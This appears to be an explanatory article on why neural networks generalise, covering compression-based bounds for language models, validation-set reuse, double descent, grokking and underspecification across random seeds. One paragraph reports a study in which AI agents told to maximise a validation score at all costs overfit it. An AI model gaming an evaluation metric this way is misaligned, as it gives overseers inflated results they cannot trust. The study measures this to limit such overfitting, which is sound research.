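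Uniform convergence requires measured and true error to agree for every learned model on every data set, except for a small fraction of data sets that are excluded for all models. Almost every data set is the noise-reversed copy of another, so excluding a small fraction can't remove the problem. The best possible uniform bound is therefore nearly 1, even though every model in the class has a true error near 0. Nagarajan and Kolter also trained a wide neural network to separate points on two spheres and built a similar data set in which the network misclassified every point.

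The proof covers two-sided bounds, which limit error in both directions, as nearly all existing techniques do. It doesn't settle whether uniform convergence could work for training with explicit regularization such as weight decay. It also doesn't rule out good bounds for a modified model. Setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with few parameters, low error and a useful bound, but that bound doesn't carry over to the original classifier.

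### Bounds for language models

Recent bounds for large language models follow this route. They compress the trained model and prove something about the compressed version. The union bound above gives every model an equal share of the accepted failure probability δ, but the shares can be unequal as long as someone fixes them before seeing the data. If model h receives a share P(h), then with probability at least 1 − δ

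true loss ≤ training loss + Δ √( [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / (2m) )

where m is the number of independent examples and Δ is the range of the loss. Giving larger shares to models with short descriptions makes ln(1/P(h)) roughly 0.69 times the model's compressed size in bits. A low training loss then does prove something, provided that the model is also small when compressed.

A model's compressed size distinguishes the two kinds of run in the random-label experiment. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, and a model that reproduces them all can't normally be compressed to fewer. Its margin is at least 107 percentage points, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee about new inputs.

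In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues gave the first useful bounds of this kind for language-model pretraining. The loss on a token has no upper limit, so they capped it by mixing a small amount of uniform guessing into the model's predictions. They treated whole documents as the independent examples, because neighbouring tokens depend on one another. There are far fewer documents than tokens, so the compression had to be extreme, and the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

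In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) used individual tokens instead, with a mathematical tool that allows each token to depend on the ones before it. They proved that LLaMA2-7B, compressed to 2 bits per weight, is wrong in its first choice for the next token at most 47.5% of the time. The limit for the 70-billion-parameter version was 58.3%, while random guessing would be wrong 99.99% of the time. However, the guarantee covers passages already in the data, with only the next token drawn afresh, and does not directly apply to new passages.

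*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the token-level bound for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. In its typical example, the training loss is about 2 nats per token (log-perplexity in natural logarithms), and the bound guarantees a gap of at most 1.8 nats. The model therefore gives the correct token a probability of about 14% on its training data, as a geometric average, and the bound guarantees about 2%. That is well above the 0.002% from guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, but the observed gap for such models is usually tiny compared with the loss itself.

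The newest bounds come from better compression. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, train a student model on text that the student itself generates. At each step the student generates many batches, and a teacher model trained on real data selects one. Anyone with the same starting point and random numbers can regenerate the batches, so a complete description of the student needs only the list of selections. This list takes few bits when the student and teacher already make similar predictions. For models with billions of parameters, the description comes to about 1 bit per parameter. In Finzi and colleagues' example, reducing the description from 3 bits per parameter to 1, with everything else unchanged, would lower the guaranteed gap from about 1.8 to about 0.8 nats. Qiu and colleagues report the tightest bounds so far at this scale, and the bounds improve as models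 grow.

A bound can be non-vacuous and still very weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) guarantees a loss of at most 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, against 15.62 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 29,000 and 1 in 50,000, respectively, while the measured loss corresponds to about 1 in 165.

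Fine-tuning allows tighter guarantees because only the change to the model needs to be described. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They then transferred what it had learned into a student model with very few adjustable numbers. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy, but above the accuracy of the model before fine-tuning in all four domains. After this compression, the student kept 84% to 97% of the fine-tuned model's performance. A standard fine-tuning method without the extra compression gave only vacuous bounds.

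### What held-out examples prove

These bounds help to explain why large models generalise, but held-out data is better for measuring how well a particular model does. Zhu and colleagues used between 440,000 and 2.5 million training problems per domain to compute their bounds. Ten thousand fresh problems would have given a margin of 1.4 points without any compression, because the model was fixed before anyone drew them. *Calibrating your confidence* (2026) notes that the best theoretical bounds for neural networks are still significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary train/test split.

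The margin grows when an engineer also uses the same examples to choose the model, as in early stopping. If the engineer saves 100 checkpoints and picks the one that scores best on 10,000 validation examples, the union bound applies with M = 100.

| Models compared on the same 10,000 examples | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 2.0 points |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 points |

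If 100 unrelated models all had a true accuracy of 75%, luck alone would lift the best score to about 76.1%. Checkpoints from one run make similar mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller. Scoring the chosen model once on a separate test set of 10,000 examples brings the margin back to 1.4 points.

The table assumes that the list of models does not depend on the validation scores. Early stopping satisfies this assumption because the scores don't affect what the checkpoints contain. The assumption fails when developers use a score to design the next model.

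In an extreme case, someone submits 1,000 sets of random yes-or-no answers to a 10,000-question validation set, reverses every set that scores below 50%, and takes a majority vote. Each set is then very slightly better than chance on those questions, and the vote scores about 60% on them, but it is still right only half the time on new questions. If the 1,000 models had been fixed in advance, the margin would have been only 2.3 points. But the final model depended on 1,000 yes-or-no decisions based on the scores, so it was one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, for which the margin is 19 points.

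Limiting the feedback therefore limits the damage. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) studied AI agents that design and train models on their own. In one experiment, the agents were told only whether each new model beat the previous best. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 attempts and at most 7 improvements, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. Across eight data sets, the agents did at least as well with this one-bit feedback as with full scores. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses a similar method for agents that modify themselves, dividing the allowed error among all possible histories of accepted and rejected changes.

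Ordinary reuse of validation data seems to do less harm than the worst case allows. Bertran and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of successful designs, which a fresh agent could largely reproduce from a 32-token description without seeing the validation data. When they gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints, and fresh agents could not reproduce the advantage from a short description. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that it is nevertheless common to tune training settings on the test set itself, which leaves no untouched data to reveal such a gap.

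### An average, not a promise about each input

Suppose a model that was fixed in advance scores 97% on 10,000 fresh examples. With 95% confidence, its true accuracy is between 95.6% and 98.4%. This means that at least 95 out of 100 test sets drawn the same way would give an interval containing the true accuracy. The model may always be right on some kinds of input and always wrong on others, so each answer does not necessarily have a 97% chance of being right.

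For example, if 1% of patients have a rare condition, a diagnostic model could misdiagnose all of them and still be 99% accurate overall. A test set of 10,000 patients would include about 100 with the condition. Scoring those patients separately would reveal the failure, but someone has to know which group to check, and the margin for a group of 100 is 13.6 percentage points. Failures that affect one input in a million would probably not appear in the test set.

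## What happens if training continues after the metrics go flat or get worse?

As training continues, validation error often falls and then rises for good, particularly in small networks. The textbook explanation, which is the basis for early stopping, is that a network first learns the patterns its training examples share and then starts to fit their errors and chance features. In well-documented exceptions, test error rises and then falls to a new low, or accuracy on unseen data stays near chance for most of a run before jumping to almost 100%. Accuracy can also collapse very late or never improve at all.

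### When test error falls a second time

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet18 image classifiers of different widths for up to 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, with random wrong labels on about 20% of the training images. In networks too small to fit the training set, test error kept falling. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit it, test error fell and then rose, so stopping early gave the best results. In large networks, test error fell, rose as the training error approached zero, and then fell again, which is double descent over training time. In some runs with 10% wrong labels, the final test error was lower than the first minimum.

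Their explanation uses a quantity called effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. It grows with network size and training time. They hypothesise that extra complexity helps when this number is well below or well above the number of training examples, but may hurt when the two are about equal. A network that can only just fit its data has effectively one way of doing so, and forcing it to fit even a few wrong labels distorts its predictions everywhere. A network with spare capacity has many ways to fit the data, and stochastic gradient descent can find one that fits the wrong labels while still predicting well elsewhere. The hypothesis is informal because they do not define how wide the harmful range is.

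A linear model with two weights can produce the same curve in another way. Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + 10x₂, where the average of x₁² is 1 and the average of x₂² is 0.01, both in training and in use. Errors in the training answers happen to pull the first weight towards 1.6 instead of 1 but don't affect the second. With a learning rate of 0.5 and both weights starting at zero, each step halves the first weight's distance from 1.6 and shrinks the second weight's distance from 10 by only 0.5%. The training loss below excludes the error that no choice of weights could remove.

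| Steps | w₁ | w₂ | Training loss | Loss on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.780 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.200 | 0.10 | 0.570 | 0.510 |
| 7 | 1.588 | 0.34 | 0.466 | 0.639 |
| 100 | 1.600 | 3.94 | 0.183 | 0.363 |
| 500 | 1.600 | 9.18 | 0.003 | 0.183 |

The fast weight passes its correct value and overfits within a few steps, which raises the loss on new inputs. The slow weight is still improving, and eventually this lowers the loss by more than the overfitting raised it. The loss on new inputs does not drop below its step-2 value until step 42, so early stopping with a patience of less than 40 steps would return the weights from step 2, whose loss is nearly three times the final loss.

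Double descent also occurs outside deep learning. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to work done three decades before it became popular in the late 2010s, and reproduces it in a linear model. Most of that history concerns larger models rather than longer training. Double descent over training time seems to need noisy labels. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) found it only when the share of wrong labels exceeded a threshold. When Nakkiran and colleagues added no label noise, they often saw test error plateau where the peak would have been. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), which used 20% wrong labels, test error did not fall again within 4,000 epochs for networks below a certain width.

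### Fitting wrong labels without harm

A model can fit every training example, including the wrongly labelled ones, and still predict well on new inputs, which theorists call benign overfitting. The linear classifier from Nagarajan and Kolter's proof shows how this can happen. Its score on a training example combined about 4 points from the signal with about 32 from stored noise. If someone reversed 10% of the training labels, the wrong labels would cancel some of the right ones, reducing the signal's contribution to about 3.2. A wrongly labelled training example would then score about 32 − 3.2 = 28.8 in favour of its wrong label, so the classifier would fit it. New inputs would still score about 3.2 in favour of the right answer, because they do not share the stored noise.

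Even when overfitting is benign, an earlier checkpoint might have been better than one that fits the wrong labels. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) compared the two. Their training set of 7,000 CIFAR-10 images contained 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 automobiles each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. The networks could learn the automobile labels only by memorising them. The researchers measured test error on 2,000 new cats and dogs, and tracked the share of automobile labels the network had not yet fitted. They repeated this for several architectures with roughly 1, 10 and 100 parameters per training image, averaging about 30 runs each.

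Small or shallow networks got worse on cats and dogs as they memorised the automobiles, which is the textbook pattern. The larger, deeper convolutional and residual networks reached their best test error after they had fitted every random label, and early stopping did not visibly improve it.

In this experiment, the network might have handled automobiles separately because they are easy to tell apart from pets. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore also gave random labels to some of the cats and dogs. The experiment used squared error, a constant learning rate and no weight decay, so in other runs they used cross-entropy, data augmentation and a learning-rate schedule. The pattern held in both cases. They limit their hypothesis to image classification by large, deep networks that already perform competitively.

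They analysed a simpler learner exactly to find out whether training to the end can be optimal. This learner, a kernel method, predicts by adding up a new input's similarities to the training examples, each multiplied by a learned weight. The measure of similarity stays fixed during training. In their setup, some labels follow a hidden linear rule and the rest are random. The similarity measure has a linear part, which lets the model learn the rule, and a higher-order part. When inputs have many dimensions, the higher-order part makes each training example similar almost only to itself, so the model can use it to store individual labels.

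The balance between the two parts determines what happens late in training:

- If the linear part is too strong, the model has to bend its version of the rule to fit the random labels. Test error falls and then rises, so early stopping helps.
- If the storing part is too strong, test error falls until the model has fitted everything, but the final error is higher than another kernel would give. The storing part affects new predictions like a penalty on large weights, and here the penalty is too heavy.
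- At the boundary between these cases, the fully trained model has the lowest test error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time.

The point at which early stopping starts to help depends on the share of random labels but not on the number of examples. For one kernel in the paper, that point is about 26% random labels, and the gains plotted are only a few tenths of a percentage point. When the linear part is too strong, an explicit penalty of the right strength works better than early stopping. It reaches the lowest error in the family, which early stopping can approach but not match.

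The analysis proves that fitting random labels need not worsen performance on new inputs, but it does not prove that deep networks avoid this harm in the same way. Unlike a kernel, whose similarity measure is fixed, a network learns its own internal representation. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not establish how training would produce a representation with the right balance, or which features of size and architecture matter. Earlier theoretical studies of shallow networks that learn representations found that fitting noisy labels eventually harmed performance.

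### Grokking

In the label-noise experiments, the networks were already useful before they fitted the last labels. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, described a more extreme delay. They trained small transformers to fill in tables of mathematical operations, such as division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, and x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its value. They used half of the equations for training and the other half for validation.

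Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000, then rose to nearly 100% by about step 1,000,000. Validation loss got worse from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it began to fall. Early stopping with any ordinary patience setting would have ended this run with a model that had memorised half the table but could not predict the rest.

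Such a long delay appeared when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise at all, and it is not typical of training in general. With more data, the two accuracy curves stayed closer together. For one operation, when the training set held 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the median time five to eight times as long. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training. Within the allotted steps, the network never generalised on some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

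### How a general solution forms out of sight

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what a network had learned when it grokked. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs.

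The trained network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. If each number from 0 to 112 marks a position on a dial, one unit is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees. To add 100 and 50, rotate by 318.6 degrees and then by 159.3. The total is 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, or 37 units, and 150 − 113 is indeed 37. The network performs this calculation with sines and cosines. For each possible answer c, it computes

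cos( 2πk(a + b − c) / 113 )

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct sum. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers wrap around the dial. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost level with the right one. The network adds up the waves for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which reinforce one another at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

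Removing these five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% slightly improved it. This is strong evidence that the network uses the rotation method, at least for this task and these settings. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other training settings produce different circuits for the same problem.

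Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They measured the loss with only the five key frequencies kept, and again with only those five removed. Both losses changed steadily well before test accuracy jumped. They divide training into three phases. The network first memorises the training pairs. It then builds the rotation circuit while training accuracy stays at 100% and test accuracy stays low. Finally, test accuracy jumps as weight decay removes the memorised material.

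The jump comes late because both mechanisms contribute to every answer. On pairs outside the training set, the memorised part adds noise that *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes as heavily hampering the general algorithm. Suppose the rotation circuit gives the right answer a 3-point lead, but the memorised part shifts each of the 113 possible answers' scores up or down by around 10 points. Some wrong answer will then almost always score highest. If the shifts shrink to 0.5 points, the right answer will nearly always score highest, even if the rotation circuit has not changed. Because accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest, a gradual change in the scores appears as a sudden jump.

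These measures are hard to use as a general warning system. The researchers found the key frequencies by studying the finished network, which doesn't exist yet when someone is deciding whether to stop a run. For most tasks, nobody knows what the general solution would look like inside the model.

Researchers also disagree about what causes the delay. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without regularisation, but Power and colleagues saw it in a division run that used no weight decay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to the overall size of the weights. Training loss plotted against that size is roughly L-shaped and test loss is roughly U-shaped, so a network with overly large weights can have almost no training loss and still predict badly. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks.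 Weight size cannot fully explain the delay, however, because some networks grok while their weights are growing. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which suggests that the delay does not depend on circuits like those in transformers.

### Why the parameters keep moving at 100% accuracy

Training can still change a model after it classifies every training example correctly, because cross-entropy never reaches zero. For two classes, the loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score in favour of the correct class. A score of 5 gives a loss of 0.0067. Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier doubles the score to 10 and cuts the loss to 0.000045 without changing any prediction. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that when a linear classifier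 can separate the two classes, the loss can approach zero only as the weights grow without limit. With squared error, by contrast, the gradient is exactly zero once every output equals its target.

The predictions of a linear classifier depend on the direction of its weights, not their length. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* proves that this direction keeps changing as the weights grow. It approaches the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. After t steps, the weights are

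w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded. The influence of the remainder on the direction therefore shrinks only as 1/log t, while the training loss shrinks roughly as 1/t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls about a thousandfold, but the error in the direction only halves. The boundary can therefore still be moving when the loss curve looks completely flat.

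*On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) shows how generalisation can be delayed in a linear model. The classifier has weights w and an offset b, so its boundary lies at a distance |b|/|w| from the origin, while the best boundary passes through the origin. Late in training, the examples nearest the boundary determine the offset. If one class has many more of these examples than the other, the offset moves away from zero, and the classifier temporarily gets wrong some inputs it had classified correctly. The offset stays bounded while the weights keep growing, so the boundary eventually returns to the origin, but its distance shrinks only as 1/log t, where t is training time.

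The theory covers linear classifiers and certain kinds of deep network. *Position* (2026) cites experiments on MNIST and CIFAR in which the margins of deep networks also kept growing after training error had reached zero. A larger margin often, but not always, helps on new inputs, and further training can move a network away from a good solution.

### When waiting does harm, or nothing

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, continued training long after most grokking studies stop. They trained a three-layer network on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST for ten million steps, without weight decay and with starting weights eight times their usual size. Training accuracy reached its maximum between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Accuracy on 10,000 test digits then rose sharply, peaked at around step 1,000,000, and collapsed while training accuracy remained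 perfect. They call this collapse anti-grokking, and also observed it in a small transformer trained on modular addition.

According to the paper's abstract, test accuracy fell back to chance in both cases, but the plotted accuracy for the digits ends at about 50%, well above the 10% expected by chance. With weight decay, test accuracy declined only slightly. The network was trained on squared error, so the endless growth caused by cross-entropy does not explain the collapse. The optimiser, AdamW, may have contributed, because it divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size and can therefore take substantial steps even when the gradient is tiny.

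Prakash and Martin tried to detect the collapse without any data, using WeightWatcher, an open-source tool that examines only a model's weights. Its first test shuffles the entries of a layer's weight matrix and computes the eigenvalues of the resulting correlation matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. For a matrix of well-behaved random numbers, theory predicts the range in which the eigenvalues should fall. Shuffling destroys any pattern in the weights' placement, so an eigenvalue far outside that range points to something odd in the weights' values, such as a shifted average. The tool calls such an outlier a correlation trap. Its second test leaves the matrix unshuffled and fits a number, α, that describes how quickly the largest eigenvalues become rarer as their size increases. According to the theory behind the tool, an α of about 2 is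 ideal and lower values indicate overfitting.

| Digit network without weight decay | Before generalising (step 100,000) | Best test accuracy (step 1,000,000) | After collapse (step 10,000,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average traps, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Average traps, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average α | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

The traps distinguish the collapsed network from the earlier stages, which training accuracy cannot do. But traps also appeared in the run with weight decay, where test accuracy barely fell, so their presence does not show how severe a collapse is. The second signal is less consistent, because α rose after the collapse in the modular-addition network instead of falling. Martin created the tool, and the evidence comes from two small setups. Prakash and Martin also found many layers with α below 2 in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight language models, and suggest that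 this may hurt performance, but they do not show that it does. A test set, when available, detects a collapse more directly, and an engineer who has saved checkpoints can go back to the best one.

No earlier checkpoint helps if the model never generalises. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained transformers on single-digit addition and subtraction, withholding only the four problems that combine 5 and 7. A model with 10.6 million parameters scored 98% on each operation. The withheld problems count towards that score and make up 2 of the 100 problems for each operation, so they were the only ones the model got wrong. Barron and White trained it for 1.5 million iterations to see whether it would eventually grok, but it still got all 40 attempts at the withheld problems wrong.

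This was a single run with a very low learning rate, one millionth, so the model might have generalised under other settings. A much smaller model, with 1,460 parameters, solved all the withheld problems, so the training data did contain enough information to solve them. But it had not learned addition in general. It got every problem wrong when Barron and White tested it on additions involving numbers from 10 to 19.

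At step 50,000, a run that will grok (generalise long after fitting the training data) and a run that will only memorise can look identical, with perfect training accuracy and chance-level validation accuracy. Whether further training helps depends on the task, the amount of data and the training settings, and a flat curve does not indicate how likely it is to help.

### Is there grokking in language-model pretraining?

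Grokking experiments train a model on the same small data set thousands of times. Language model pretraining usually uses most of its text only once or a few times, and it has no separate training and test sets for each ability. Researchers who look for grokking in pretraining therefore have to redefine fitting and generalising.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a pretraining text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on benchmarks in mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. They then grouped texts by when the model memorised them and benchmark questions by when its answers became reliably correct, and matched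 groups of texts to groups of questions with similar content.

They found no single moment at which the whole model generalised. In the matched groups, however, benchmark accuracy jumped after the loss on the related texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later. They call this local grokking. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of the sub-networks in each layer. The routes taken by different texts became more similar after their losses had levelled off, which suggests that the model was still reorganising how it processed them.

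The change in routing is good evidence that a model can keep learning while its loss is flat. The evidence for grokking is weaker. Sorting questions by when the model starts to answer them reliably guarantees that each group's accuracy rises at about that time, so the jumps are partly a product of the method. A low loss also need not mean memorisation, since the model can accurately predict some texts it has not yet trained on, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Answering a mathematics question is also a different task from predicting a mathematical text, so one could be harder than the other.

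In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the delay, and that Li and colleagues had no validation split. Muckatira and colleagues built one from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "The students perform" and "The student perform". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For each pair, they checked whether the phrase containing the contrast occurred word for word in the training text. Pairs whose phrase occurred there formed the training split, and the rest formed the validation split.

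The models had 35 to 130 million parameters and were trained for 2,000 steps. For five kinds of grammatical contrast, the 60-million-parameter models in the main experiments reached 80% accuracy on the pairs with familiar phrases 100 to 900 steps before they did on the other pairs. Delays this long were rare when the pairs were split at random into groups of the same sizes.

| Study | What counts as fitting | What counts as generalising | Delay |
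|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | Near-perfect accuracy on the training equations | Near-perfect accuracy on the other equations | Up to about a million steps |
| Li and colleagues | Low, stable loss on a pretraining text | Correct benchmark answers after fine-tuning | Varies between groups of data |
| Muckatira and colleagues | 80% accuracy on pairs with a phrase from the training text | 80% accuracy on the other pairs | 100 to 900 steps |

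This second study is closer to the original experiments because it compares performance on the same task. But the training loss was still falling smoothly throughout, so nothing had converged. The main analysis also covered only five of BLiMP's 67 data sets. Six met the researchers' conditions, which included reaching 80% within the run, but they dropped one because it showed no delay. Phrases in the training text probably also contain more common words, which would make those pairs easier regardless of memorisation, and random splits do not control for that. The researchers also counted a pair as familiar even if its phrase first appeared after the model had learned to judge the pair correctly.

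Both studies suggest that a language model can acquire particular abilities at times that can't be identified from its overall loss. Neither study found a language model that had stopped improving on its training text, failed on new examples of the same task, and then learned to solve them with further training.

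## Why do models with the same test score behave differently on unfamiliar inputs?

Models can reach the same score on held-out data by relying on different features of the input, so they can behave differently when the inputs change. A training task is underspecified when many different models score about equally well on held-out data.

In the earlier example where the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, training leaves w₂ at its starting value if x₂ is always zero in the training data. Suppose three runs start with w₂ at 0, 1 and 3. All three converge to a training and validation loss of zero. On new inputs where x₂ varies as much as x₁, their losses are 0.5, 0 and 2. The second run does best only because it happened to start with the correct value of w₂.

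### What underspecification means

Write R_P(f) for the expected loss of model f on inputs from the training source P. The near-equal models form the set

F* = { f : R_P(f) ≤ R_min + ε }

where R_min is the lowest expected loss among the models the training procedure could return, and ε is a difference too small to matter. The procedure is underspecified if F* contains many models. This does harm when the loss on some other source Q, which the model will meet in use, varies widely within F*.

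D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish underspecification from a conflict between training and intended use. In a conflict, the model that scores best on the training source is bad for the intended use, so every run should have roughly the same defect. In an underspecified task, F*, the set of models with equally good test scores, may contain a good model, but nothing in the training procedure favours it. Retraining with different seeds can therefore reveal underspecification, though it tends to understate the problem because it explores only a small part of F*.

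An epidemic forecast is a simple example. In a standard model, each infected person infects others at a rate β and stays infectious for an average of D days. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the growth rate is 0.2 per day, as it is with β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both settings fit the early data equally well, but in the first about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 4.5%. The forecast depends on where the search for β and D began.

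### Training the same model again

D'Amour and colleagues made the first broad case that this happens in practical systems, with experiments on photographs, medical images, language, health records and genetics. For photographs, they trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on a much bigger image collection, 30 times with different seeds and starting weights. They tested every model on corrupted copies of the ImageNet test photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the average accuracy and its standard deviation across runs, both in percentage points.

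| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

On some types of image corruption, accuracy varied more than ten times as much across runs with different random seeds as it did on ordinary photographs, and a run's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the corrupted ones. The seed explains the differences between runs, but not the average drop in accuracy. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points on average, and even a run with a favourable seed lost around 50.

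D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina ten times, each time from different random starting weights. They tested the resulting models on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. AUC varied more between runs on the new camera than on the standard test set. The difference in variation was still statistically significant (p = 0.007) in a test that accounted for the new-camera set's smaller size, 287 images against 3,712. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly differed on the new one.

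Language models can differ far more. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small final classifier and in the order of the training examples. On held-out examples from the same source as the training data, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

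McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a test set built to catch models that rely on shared words. A model might have learned, for example, that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This rule fails when subject and object swap places, because "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The copies' accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%. Most of the variation came from one of the six main categories in HANS, and the copies behaved fairly consistently on the other five.

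McCoy and colleagues suggest that copies that begin from the same pretrained weights end up so far apart because the loss surface has many local minima with equally low training loss. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that handled word order and the copies that relied on shared words lie in separate basins of the loss surface.

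### Six speech models

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a similar split in speech recognition. They fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, a released speech model, six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech. Every run began from the same weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the examples and the random choices in dropout. They measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken.

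On held-out audiobook recordings, the best and worst of the six runs differed in error by 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they differed by 8.57 points. The run with the lowest error on the audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice, so an engineer choosing by validation score would have picked the worst run for Common Voice. In a version of the model with 8 billion parameters, three seeds differed by 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

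Harder recordings could explain some of this, since error rates can vary more when they are high. Ginjala and colleagues therefore divided the standard deviation across seeds by the average error rate. The result was 1.1% on clean audiobook recordings, 4.7% on difficult ones and 18.6% on Common Voice, which suggests that the change of source matters more than difficulty. Turning dropout off removed only about a fifth of the variation in their main fairness measure, and less in the three others they tested. The main cause is probably the order of the training examples, although they did not control for small differences in how the hardware adds up numbers.

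The study mainly examined how error rates differ between groups of speakers. Black speakers had the highest error rate in a comparison by ethnicity, and their error rates across the six runs spanned 4.68 points. The usual error bar for a single run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. For comparison, Ginjala and colleagues also varied how strongly the model compresses audio. In a grid of three seeds and three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups and compression for 8.3%. For gaps by gender and age, compression accounted for about 90% of the variation.

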